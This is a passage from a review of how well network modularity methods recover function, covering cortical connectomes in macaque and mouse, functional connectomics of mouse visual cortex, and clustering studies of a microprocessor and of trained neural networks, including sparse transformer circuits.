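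Modules might still explain part of the advantage that real wiring has in the trained models, because rewiring destroys them too. Cho and colleagues suggest trying controls that preserve community structure next. Shiu and colleagues' model would be better for this, because its predictions have already been tested experimentally. Researchers could shuffle connections only within each pair of Kunin and colleagues' modules, tune each shuffled network separately, and count how many of the 164 predictions are still correct.

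## The mammalian cortex: dense wiring and weak modules

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron, so researchers have mostly looked for modules in maps of cortical areas. The cortex is the brain's outer sheet, and anatomists divide it into areas that differ in their cells, connections and functions. A macaque has about 100. Early maps of these areas showed few connections and clear modules. Using more sensitive methods, researchers have since found connections between most pairs of areas, and the modules in these newer maps are much less clear.

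### Sparse maps with clear clusters

For decades, researchers built area-level maps by collecting results from published tracer experiments. One widely used cat network has 53 areas in one hemisphere and 826 connections, 30% of the number possible. According to *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, its areas form four clusters that closely follow function, one for vision, one for hearing, one for touch and movement, and one frontolimbic.

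Collected data of this kind have two weaknesses. First, *Estimating the impact of structural directionality* notes that the cat experiments used different tracers, methods and area boundaries. Second, many pairs of areas had never been tested. In *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013) point out that researchers had counted untested connections as absent in several macaque networks, which gave densities of only 5% to 25%. Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen were more careful in 1991. They found 32% of the possible connections among 32 visual areas, listed the untested pairs, and predicted that the true figure would be about 45%.

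Researchers still use the collected data. *A hierarchy index for networks in the brain reveals a complex entangled organizational structure* (Pathak, Menon and Sinha, 2024) analysed a macaque network so sparse that its two most distant regions are eight steps apart, and found modules that each contain several successive levels of processing.

### Filling in the missing connections

Using the same method throughout, Markov and colleagues injected 29 macaque areas with a retrograde tracer, which axon endings take up and carry back to the cell body, and counted the labelled neurons in every other area. They found 36% more connections than earlier studies had reported. They tested all 812 possible connections among the 29 injected areas, counting each direction separately, and found 536 of them (66%).

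Gămănuţ, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *The Mouse Cortical Connectome, Characterized by an Ultra-Dense Cortical Graph, Maintains Specificity*, did the same for 19 areas in the mouse and found 334 of 342 possible connections, or 98% (reported as 97%). Earlier estimates for the mouse were much lower. The Allen Institute's first analysis put the density between 35% and 53%, but more than 70% of its injections covered several areas at once, so it relied on a computer model to separate their outputs. Gămănuţ and colleagues reanalyzed the institute's raw data using only the injections confined to one area and got 92%. Ypma and Bullmore (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of Tract-Tracing Experiments Demonstrates a Dense, Complex Cortical Network*, had already argued that background noise in such experiments hides weak connections, and their reanalysis gave 73%.

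| Network | Areas | Share of possible connections present | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, collected from many studies | 53 | 30% | *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* |
| Macaque, collected from many studies | 85 | 33% | *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* |
| Macaque, one method throughout | 29 | 66% | Markov and colleagues |
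| Mouse, one method throughout | 19 | 97% | Gămănuţ and colleagues |

A very sensitive method can also find connections that are not there, for example if tracer leaks into a neighbouring area. Gămănuţ and colleagues made 102 injections and analysed only the 27 that stayed inside one area. They also repeated injections in five areas, and connections averaging more than 24 labelled neurons appeared almost every time. Weak connections are detected less reliably in the macaque, where 10 of 13 repeated injections missed at least one connection that another injection into the same area had found. If we drop macaque pathways with fewer than ten neurons per injection, the density falls from 66% to 53%, which is still well above the earlier estimates.

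### How missed connections sharpened the modules

The newly found macaque connections mostly join distant areas in different regions of the cortex, such as the visual and frontal regions. Suppose there are two regions of ten areas each. All 45 pairs inside each region are connected, and an early survey finds only 10 connections between the regions. If each region is a module, 90 of the 100 connections lie inside a module, and half would by chance, so $Q=0.9-0.5=0.4$. A better survey then finds 36% more connections, all of them between the regions. Now 90 of 136 connections lie inside a module, and $Q$ falls to 0.16 even though the brain is the same.

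In the limit where every pair of areas is connected, there are no modules to find unless we take connection strengths into account. If a module has $n_s$ of the $n$ areas, it contains a share $n_s(n_s-1)/n(n-1)$ of the edges, and chance predicts $(n_s/n)^2$. Subtracting and adding up over the modules gives

$$Q=-\sum_s\frac{n_s(n-n_s)}{n^2(n-1)},$$

which is 0 for a single module and negative for every other partition. The mouse network is close to this limit. Splitting the 19 areas into groups of ten and nine would give a $Q$ of −0.016 even if all eight missing connections ran between the groups.

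The early networks also seemed to have a "small-world" structure, in which the neighbours of a node tend to connect to each other but only a few steps separate any two nodes. Researchers considered this a good design for a brain that needs both specialised clusters and quick communication between them. High density makes the description nearly empty. If a share $\rho$ of the pairs are connected directly and all the others are two steps apart, the mean path length is

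$$\rho\times1+(1-\rho)\times2=2-\rho.$$

The formula gives an average path length of 1.02 for the mouse. Every unconnected pair of areas must have a two-step route, because there are 17 possible areas in between and the other seven missing connections can block at most seven of them. For the macaque, the formula gives 1.34, provided no pair is more than two steps apart. When every pair is within two steps, the detailed arrangement of the connections doesn't affect the average path length.

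Clustering in the macaque cortex can also be at most 1.5 times its value in a random network. Two neighbours of a node are connected with a probability equal to the density $\rho$ in a random network, and at most 1 in any network. At a density of 5%, the limit would be 20 times the random value. Markov and colleagues reached the same conclusion by rewiring simulated networks, in which adding random shortcuts hardly shortened the paths above a density of about 42%.

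### Strength and distance

The connections vary widely in strength. Markov and colleagues measure a connection's strength as the share of labelled neurons outside the target area that lie in the source area. These shares span five orders of magnitude in both the macaque and the mouse, and *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* reports the same range in the marmoset. Each area also has its own pattern of strong and weak inputs, which is fairly consistent across repeated injections in different animals.

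Distance accounts for much of this variation. The number of labelled neurons falls exponentially with the length $d$ of the projection:

$$p(d)=c\,e^{-\lambda d}.$$

In the macaque, $\lambda$ is 0.188 per millimetre, so the number halves about every 3.7 millimetres, and at 40 millimetres it is about 1,800 times lower than at zero distance. In the much smaller mouse brain, $\lambda$ is 0.68 per millimetre and the number halves about every millimetre. Distance also affects whether two areas are connected at all. In the macaque, 99% of the areas within 10 millimetres of a target project to it, compared with fewer than 40% of those at least 40 millimetres away.

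This rule can create modules by itself. Suppose ten areas lie in a row, each connected to all the others, and connection strength halves with every step along the row. No partition of this network can score above 0 if the strengths are ignored, but including them gives $Q=0.27$ for a cut in the middle, because most of the total strength is between near neighbours. The row has no real boundary, though, and moving the cut by one area still gives 0.24.

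To test how much of the macaque network the distance rule could reproduce, Markov and colleagues generated random networks in which projections became exponentially rarer with length, and others in which every length was equally likely. The macaque network has 13 cliques of ten areas, where a clique is a group of areas that all connect to each other in both directions. The networks built with the distance rule closely matched the number of cliques of each size, while those that ignored distance had none with eight or more areas. The distance rule also did much better at reproducing a property related to modularity, which is how efficiently each area's neighbours could communicate as weak links were removed.

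These tests do not score modules directly, so they do not show whether any of the macaque's modules are stronger than distance predicts. Researchers could check by generating many networks with the distance rule, partitioning them with the same algorithm as the real network, and comparing the weighted $Q$ scores. The result is hard to guess because neighbouring areas usually have related functions. Visual areas could form a module because they need to communicate or because they lie side by side, and they may have developed side by side because they need to communicate.

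### Weighted modules in the mouse and the macaque

Gămănuţ and colleagues ordered the mouse areas by the similarity of their inputs and outputs and found two groups. In one, visual areas connect strongly to each other and receive strong input from parietal, auditory and retrosplenial cortex. In the other, areas for touch receive strong input from areas for movement, taste and the internal organs. Other areas, including the cingulate cortex, provide similar input to both groups. *Connectomes: from a sparsity of networks to large-scale databases* (Kaiser, 2023) describes an earlier mouse project that used 240 connections and found eight subnetworks: four for sensation and movement, two medial and two lateral.

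Discarding weak connections makes the groups clearer. Markov and colleagues removed the weakest connections in the macaque cortex until only the strongest 130 of 536 remained, stopping just before some areas became unreachable from others. The areas then clustered by function. The remaining connections averaged 16 millimetres in length and the removed ones 27 millimetres, so the procedure also removed most of the long-distance connections.

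The same procedure gave weaker clusters in the mouse, because many of its 90 strongest connections run between groups. For example, the primary visual area projects strongly to the area that processes touch from the whiskers, whereas the macaque has no strong connections between its primary sensory areas. Gămănuţ and colleagues cite a prediction that larger brains have sparser cortical networks. If so, modules might be clearer in humans than in mice, and the mouse could be a poor guide to how separate the senses are in humans.

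### Modules that need not be dense

A search for a high $Q$ can only return dense groups, so Betzel, Medaglia and Bassett (2017), in *Diversity of meso-scale architecture in human and non-human connectomes*, compared this method with a block model that accounts for connection strengths. They applied both methods to networks of brain areas from the fly, mouse, rat, macaque and human. They ran each method 250 times for each number of modules from two to ten.

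Betzel and colleagues classified pairs of modules with the scheme that Betzel later used for the fly larva. The modularity search found almost only assortative pairs, while the block model found mostly assortative pairs, many core-periphery pairs and a few disassortative ones. To measure how much of each brain fits the traditional picture, they looked for the largest set of modules in which every module is denser than the connections between any two. This set contained about 75% of the areas in humans, but on average 58% in the mouse and 37% in the fly.

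They also tested which modules matched independent data better. In humans, they used correlations between the activity of different areas at rest, after removing the effect of distance. The block model's modules had a larger gap between the average correlation within modules and the average between modules. They had no such recordings for the mouse, so they used similarity in gene expression. The block model did better there too, with anywhere from two to eight modules.

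This is good evidence that forcing every module to be dense loses information. But the description of the mouse test mentions no correction for distance, and neighbouring areas may express similar genes because they are close together. The mouse network also came from the Allen Institute's injections, whose published analysis missed many connections. The macaque network had only 29 areas, so its ten modules average about three areas each.

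The macaque data show a core-periphery pattern that modularity would miss. Markov and colleagues found a core of 17 areas with 92% of the possible connections among them, a periphery of 12 areas with 49%, and 54% of the possible connections between the two groups. The groups are a core-periphery pair by Betzel and colleagues' definition, since 54% lies between the other two figures. But the connections between core and periphery are weaker on average than those within either group, so the groups are an assortative pair if we use average strength instead of these percentages.

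### Is the cortex modular?

People who describe the cortex as modular can fairly reply that density is the wrong measure. Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable systems require interactions between parts to be weak, not absent. A connection made by one labelled neuron in 100,000 may have little effect, and a network with most of its connection strength within groups of related areas could still work as a set of fairly independent parts. An estimate by Markov and colleagues of how much traffic the macaque network could carry supports this view. The average over all pairs of areas stayed nearly the same until they had removed about three quarters of the connections, weakest first. The estimate assumes that a pathway's capacity depends on how many axons it has.

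Sceptics can reply that the number of axons may be a poor measure of influence. Feedforward connections, which run from early sensory areas to later ones, begin and end in different layers from feedback connections, which run the other way. Feedforward connections are thought to drive their targets, and feedback connections mostly to adjust them. Weak connections also recur from one animal to another, particularly in the mouse, which would be surprising if they were only accidents of development. Markov and colleagues speculate that long-distance connections help distant areas synchronise their activity. Nobody has yet shown what most weak connections do, so it is too early to delete them from a map or to give them the same weight as strong ones.

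Modules defined in other ways may also be more useful than dense clusters. In *Projection-defined modules reveal mouse motor cortex architecture*, Falasconi, Kanodia and colleagues (2026) divided the mouse motor cortex into 16 modules by the subcortical structures they project to. These modules also differ in their connections with the rest of the cortex and in their mix of cell types. Because the neurons in each module have similar targets, the modules are closer to a block model's groups than to dense clusters. Defining modules by their outputs also suggests experiments, such as silencing one module and checking whether the movements it should influence change.

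On present evidence, the cortex has groups of strongly interconnected areas, especially in the macaque, but the boundaries between them are gradual and depend on how the analyst treats weak links. The mouse cortex does not divide well into separate modules. Even from a clear module of areas, we would learn little about how its neurons work, because, as Betzel and colleagues argue in their later review of network methods, the computations inside such a module generally cannot be worked out from the wiring diagram alone.

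### Similar neurons connect in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex

Most cortical wiring lies within areas. Markov and colleagues estimated that only about 20% of cortical connections run between them. To study the rest, researchers need maps of individual neurons. The largest one that also includes recordings of neural activity is Bae and colleagues' map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

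*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used these data to test whether neurons that respond to similar things connect more often. The team trained an artificial neural network to predict each recorded neuron's responses to videos, and used it to compare neurons' responses to 250 new ten-second clips. They then traced the connections from 148 neurons, whose outputs proofreaders had corrected, to 4,811 others.

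The team also had to deal with the problem of distance. Neurons with similar responses often lie close together, where they have more chances to connect. For each of the 148 neurons, the team therefore compared three groups of cells:

- those that received a synapse from it
- those whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received no synapse
- those in the same region whose dendrites never came that close

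The connected cells had the most similar responses on average, followed by the unconnected cells along the axon's path and then the rest. Similarity therefore seems to influence both where axons grow and which of the cells they pass become partners. The same pattern held within the primary visual area, within the higher visual areas and in both directions between them. Comparing each connection with others that the axon could easily have made is a much stricter control than any of the area-level studies could use.

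Two neurons can be similar because they respond to the same kind of feature or to the same part of the scene. The team used the model to separate the two. Axons and dendrites ran close together for longer distances when neurons shared either property. Shared features also made a synapse more likely for a given length of close contact, but a shared location generally did not.

The rule that neurons with similar responses tend to connect is reliable on average but weak for individual connections. Neurons with more similar responses had slightly larger synapses between them, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in size. Two neurons in the primary visual area formed only about one synapse for every millimetre their axon and dendrites ran close together, so even very similar neighbours usually had no connection. The rule also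 depends on how researchers measure similarity. Earlier studies had found that neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface, connect preferentially if they respond to edges at the same angle, but the team could not confirm this after controlling for position. The team suspects that most neurons in this patch of cortex prefer similar angles, so unconnected cells matched just as well.

The team also found that, for three of the four types of projection, cells receiving input from the same neuron resembled each other more than the pairwise rule predicts. This hints at groups of related cells.

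However, a preference for similar partners need not produce modules. If neurons' preferences vary gradually, each neuron could connect mostly to those with slightly different preferences, and the network would have no natural boundaries, like the ring of compass neurons in the fly. Even if there were separate groups, they could be too faint to find from the wiring alone. Suppose there are two equal groups of neurons, and two neurons connect with probability 1.2% if they are in the same group and 0.8% if they are not. The detection threshold for sparse networks described earlier requires

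$$0.012N-0.008N>2\sqrt{0.01N},$$

which means that $N$, the total number of neurons, must be more than 2,500. Proofreaders would have to trace the connections among all of them, many more than the 148 in the study. The recorded responses make the pattern visible with far fewer neurons.

Cell types predict a different part of the wiring. Bae and colleagues report that companion studies mapped a column of this cortex synapse by synapse and found that the targets of inhibitory neurons depend on cell type. As in the fly, connections could also identify some types whose shapes are hard to tell apart. The rule about similar responses covers only excitatory neurons, because the team recorded activity only from those cells. Type may therefore narrow down an inhibitory cell's partners, while similar responses help predict which of many excitatory cells will connect.

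To test whether modules add anything, researchers could set aside some of the connections in the same data, predict them from cell type, length of close contact and similarity of response, and then see whether including each neuron's module improves the predictions.

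## Clustering a microprocessor and artificial neural networks

Nobody fully understands any nervous system, so when modules fail to explain an animal's behaviour, it is hard to know whether the method is at fault. Some researchers have therefore tried the same methods on artificial systems. Engineers designed every part of a microprocessor, so its workings are fully known. An artificial neural network is harder to understand because training sets its connections, but researchers can record, change or remove any part of it as often as they like.

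### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Another team had photographed the bare silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is a switch with three terminals. All the chip's transistors follow the same known rule, so the wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

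An algorithm had already sorted the transistors in one region of the chip by their connections, much as biologists sort neurons into cell types. Some groups had recognisable functions. One contained transistors that store a digital state, and two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled how three registers (small memory stores) exchange data with a shared line.

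This meets the lowest of the four standards, a match with known parts, but the groups don't show how the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses its registers and arithmetic unit to carry it out. They don't pick out an adder either, because an adder combines transistors with different roles in the wiring.

Jonas and Kording point out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the algorithm's "types" do not exist as separate components. This criticism seems a little harsh, since the groups did reflect real differences in what identical transistors do. The result is also more relevant to cell types than to modules, because the algorithm did not look for densely connected groups.

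They then removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needs and another does not, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Testing other games would probably give a different list.

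Methods based on activity did little better. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of several regions and tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's. The test correctly detected the registers' effect on the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain, since neurons are noisy and analog, have far more inputs than transistors, and were not designed in separate blocks. They argue, however, that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic and the data are complete.

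The reply is only partly convincing. A general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every program, whereas some neurons serve a particular behaviour. Killing the worm's touch receptors eliminated specific responses to touch, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing single neurons can have marked effects in the worm and the fly. They also suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip ran a program that repeated one operation. The study shows that these methods can fail even with perfect data, but it doesn't establish that they must fail in a nervous system.

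### From trained weights to clusters

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned artificial neural networks into graphs. Each unit is a node, and units in neighbouring layers are joined by edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so excitation and inhibition of equal strength count the same. In convolutional networks, which process images with filters, each node is a filter's output channel.

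They divided each graph into 12 clusters with a spectral method related to Newman's. To score the result they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{s=1}^{k}\frac{w_s}{d_s}.$$

Here $w_s$ is the total strength of the edges leaving cluster $s$, and $d_s$ is the cluster's total degree, as in $Q$, but weighted by edge strength. For the two triangles joined by one edge, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. A lower score means better-separated clusters. Dividing the score by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leaves it.

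As a control, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again, usually 50 times. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights but changes which units they connect. The table converts some of their scores to shares. "Pruned" means they removed 90% of the weights during the last part of training, and "dropout" means they switched off random units during training.

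| Network and task | Share of strength leaving a cluster | Same, after shuffling | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned, with dropout | 85.6% | 83.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, small photographs | 68.2% | 31.8% | 0 of 5 |
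| Same, pruned, with dropout | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, a large convolutional network, photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% | 1 of 1 (100 shuffles) |

Many of the networks were more clusterable than chance, but the differences were often small. Even in the best case in the table, more than half of the strength leaves the cluster. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". When Filan and colleagues divided the networks into two clusters instead of 12, none of the pruned, fully connected networks was significantly more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself.

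To test whether the clusters come from learning, they trained networks on random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than every shuffle. The average share leaving a cluster was 72.9%, compared with 76.3% after shuffling. This gap is slightly wider than the one for pruned networks that had learned real digits without dropout.

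Filan and colleagues conclude that clusters develop along with learning. But a network trained on random labels can also have clusters, even though its task has no subtasks for them to specialise in.

They also tried a task in which the network had to add two digits shown side by side, ignoring any tens, so it could process each half of the image separately. In the pruned networks, the share leaving a cluster was 6.0 percentage points lower than after shuffling. When both digits were always the same and the network only had to name them, the difference was 0.9 points. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the differences for the two versions of the task were similar, at 3.4 and 2.9 points.

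These experiments compare clusters only with chance, so they don't meet any of the four standards. The clusters might each do a different part of the network's computation, or they might only be a by-product of how training changes weights. Rescaling the weights can also change the graph without changing the network's output.

### What happens when a cluster is removed

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what clusters of units do in several image-recognition networks. They clustered the units using either the networks' weights or the correlations between the units' activities, then split each cluster by layer. They removed each resulting group and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

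The typical weight cluster was not reliably more important than a random group. Removing a cluster did about 1.5 times as much damage as removing a random group in VGG-16, about half as much in a similar network for small photographs, and about 0.86 times as much in ResNet-18. These ratios are approximate conversions of the study's average effect scores. Each kind of network still had a larger number of highly important clusters than chance would produce, even when the average cluster was unimportant.

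If a cluster recognised particular things, such as dogs or lorries, removing it should reduce accuracy on some classes much more than on others. Hod and colleagues measured this as the gap between the classes with the largest and smallest loss of accuracy. For VGG-16's weight clusters, the gap was only about 0.65 times that for random groups. Across all the networks, they found almost no evidence that clusters specialise by class.

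They did find some evidence that the units in a cluster detect related features. They used an optimiser to design an image that excited each group of units as strongly as possible, then compared the responses of clusters and random groups. Clusters based on weights responded at most about 22% more strongly than random groups, and in some networks no more strongly. In one network, clusters based on correlated activity responded about 2.2 times as strongly as random groups, but units that tend to be active together should be easier to excite together.

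This study tests clusters by intervention, the third standard, but only partly meets it. The clusters helped predict that removing some groups would do unusual damage, but not which ability the network would lose. The random groups matched the clusters in size and layer but not in total weight, so removing some clusters may do more damage because their units have strong connections.

### Similar inputs, different effects

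Part of the difficulty is that a unit's function can mean what it responds to or how it affects the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They defined eight measures of similarity between units. Four "upstream" measures were based on how the units respond to inputs, and four "downstream" measures on how changes in the units affect the output or the error. For each measure, they then divided each layer into the clusters that gave the highest $Q$.

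Clusters from different upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did clusters from different downstream measures, but upstream clusters agreed little with downstream ones. The same mismatch was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training only slightly reduced it.

Grouping units by their inputs can give different modules than grouping them by their outputs. Suppose a network has four units. Units 1 and 2 receive input X, and units 3 and 4 receive input Y. Units 1 and 3 drive output P, and units 2 and 4 drive output R. Grouping by input gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and grouping by output gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. No pair of units is together in both partitions, and the adjusted Rand index between them is −0.5.

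We can't tell from the weights which partition is right. If all the connections are equally strong, the inputs, units and outputs form a ring of eight nodes. Four ways of cutting the ring into equal halves tie for the lowest n-cut, 0.5. Two group the units by input and two by output.

Lange and colleagues did not cluster weights or test their clusters by removing them, but their result affects how to interpret the second standard, agreement with recorded activity. Correlated activity is an upstream measure, so a module that matches it perfectly may still be a poor guide to how its neurons affect behaviour.

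They also found that dropout raised $Q$ more than any other training method they tried, apparently by making units near-copies of each other, so that one can take over when another is switched off. The number of clusters hardly changed. Dropout had also made the weights more clusterable in some of Filan and colleagues' experiments, possibly for the same reason. A high score can therefore reflect redundancy instead of a division of labour.

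### Building the modules in

Researchers can avoid having to find modules by creating them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules and varied the number of connections between them. In the main experiment, each module had 25 units and received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one module's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other's if not. In principle, each module needs only to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

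Every unit connects to all the units in its own module, and a share $p$ of the possible connections between modules exists. The modularity score is then

$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which is 0 when $p=1$ and reaches 0.5 when there are no connections between modules. A $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to $p=1/9$, or about 69 connections in each direction. With only ten in each direction, $Q$ is 0.484.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate network to read each digit from each module's activity, removed one module and measured how much performance fell, and checked how a module's activity changed when only one of the digits changed. All three measures gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum.

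In Pan and colleagues' analysis, the worm's best partition had six modules and a $Q$ of 0.491. The maximum for six equal modules is 0.833, so the worm's $Q$ is about 59% of the maximum, while a two-module toy network with a $Q$ of 0.4 reaches 80% of its own maximum. This comparison is a reason not to assume that the worm's modules have separate functions, though a toy network is weak evidence about worms.

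Specialisation depended on more than the wiring. Modules specialised more when they had few units or connections and when each received its own input, and less when the two digits tended to be the same. Specialisation also changed over time, and in networks with many connections between modules it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate.

Modules have a better chance in this design than in any connectome, because the researchers fixed the correct partition before training and could remove each module cleanly. Still, only the most extremely separated modules met the third standard.

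Other studies suggest that separating a network's functions produces separate wiring more easily than separating its wiring produces separate functions. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks (networks with loops) trained so that two chosen groups of units carried different information. The weights became more modular than in ordinary training, and an algorithm recovered the two groups almost perfectly (normalised mutual information 0.926). According to the published version, the functions separated before the weights did. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that adding noise that grows with a unit's activity can also make the weights modular when the task has separable parts.

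In contrast, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing the weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of units compete for inputs did produce groups that responded to particular classes, with little loss of accuracy.

### Small circuits in sparse networks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero but not specifying any modules. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze everything outside it at its average activity.

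The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for their tasks.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

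1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, a later component uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's signal, which determines the matching mark.

Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models.

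For these few tasks, the account meets the highest standard because it gives each step of the mechanism and the team used it to correctly predict a failure they had not yet observed. Its scope is narrow. The team spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, more complex circuits were less tidy, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

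But Gao and colleagues did not find these circuits by clustering. They started from a task and removed everything the task didn't need. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. An algorithm that looks for groups with mostly internal connections would be unlikely to pick out this one.

### More modular weights, equally complex decisions

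Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether more modular weights mean simpler computation in a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the network's weights after training, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The measure of modularity was the average n-cut of shuffled copies of the network minus the network's own n-cut, so a larger difference means more modular weights.

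For each of 100 classes, Zhang also found a small set of nodes, called a circuit, that could reproduce the network's decisions about whether a picture belonged to that class. To make the comparison fair, Zhang trimmed the circuits until they all reproduced their networks' decisions equally well.

| | Original network | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
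| Nodes in a class circuit | 15.0% on average | 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more | 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more |
| Nodes shared by nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | – | Little change | About 11% higher |

The weights became nearly four times as modular, but the circuits became slightly larger and no more separate. Further training without removing any weights enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, which accounts for only part of the increase. Most of the added modularity at 70% came from which weights Zhang removed. The gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54 when the shuffled copies kept the same pattern of missing weights.

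To check that the circuits were meaningful, Zhang then removed 70% of the weights without further training and restored some of them for one class at a time. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. The circuits therefore pass a test of the third standard. However, the modularity score did not predict whether they would be simple.

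This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, partly because the two teams counted different things. Zhang's circuits also had about three and nine times fewer connections after pruning, but only because the whole network had fewer. Some of Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold difference could have the same cause, although that would not explain how easily they could read the quotation circuit. The timing probably matters too. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, so their models had to learn with few connections, whereas Zhang removed weights from a network that had already learned to use many.

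### Functions that no group of units contains

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, grouped weights by their effects. They trained networks on five known rules ($a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$), silenced one weight at a time and measured the damage to each rule. For each rule, they kept the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most. In 30 networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the weights kept for a rule largely preserved performance on that rule and did worse on the others.

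A stronger penalty concentrated each rule's influence in fewer weights, especially near the output. On a score that rises as weights specialise in single rules, the last hidden layer reached 0.883 with a strong penalty and 0.277 without one. The early layers remained mostly shared between rules. An intervention test supports these groups, but the team found them by measuring function and could not have found them from a partition of the weights.

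Some functions may not belong to any group of units. Suppose two units have activities $h_1$ and $h_2$, and later layers use the sum $h_1+h_2$ for one task and the difference $h_1-h_2$ for another. Both units serve both tasks, so dividing the units into groups cannot separate the tasks. But an experimenter can remove the sum and leave the difference intact, because the two are independent directions in the units' joint activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports this kind of separation in vision models, language models and recurrent networks. In language models, removing certain directions separated grammar from meaning, although the two used overlapping sets of units.

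None of these studies clusters the weights of a network whose mechanism is already known and then checks whether the clusters match it. Researchers could now do this with the sparse models and circuits that Gao and colleagues have released. They could divide a model's weight graph into modules, keep that division fixed, and check whether the quotation circuit's nodes share a module more often than equally well-connected nodes from the same layers. They could then remove the shared module and see whether the model loses the ability to close quotations but keeps its other skills.

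## How weight graphs differ from wiring diagrams

Most modules that researchers have found in trained weights are weak, and few match a function. This could be a reason to doubt modules in brains, or it may only mean that weights are harder to cluster than synapses. A weight graph, with units as nodes and trained weights as edges, looks much like a connectome, but the two differ in ways that affect what a module means.

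| | Wiring diagram | Weight graph | Effect on modules in the weight graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge strength | Count of physical synapses | Number that can change without changing the output | Less informative |
| Cost of distance | Long fibres use space and energy | None | Weaker, but easier to interpret |
| Density | Few neuron pairs connect | Most weights are nonzero | Less informative |
| Routes between parts | Separate fibres | Often one shared channel | Less informative |
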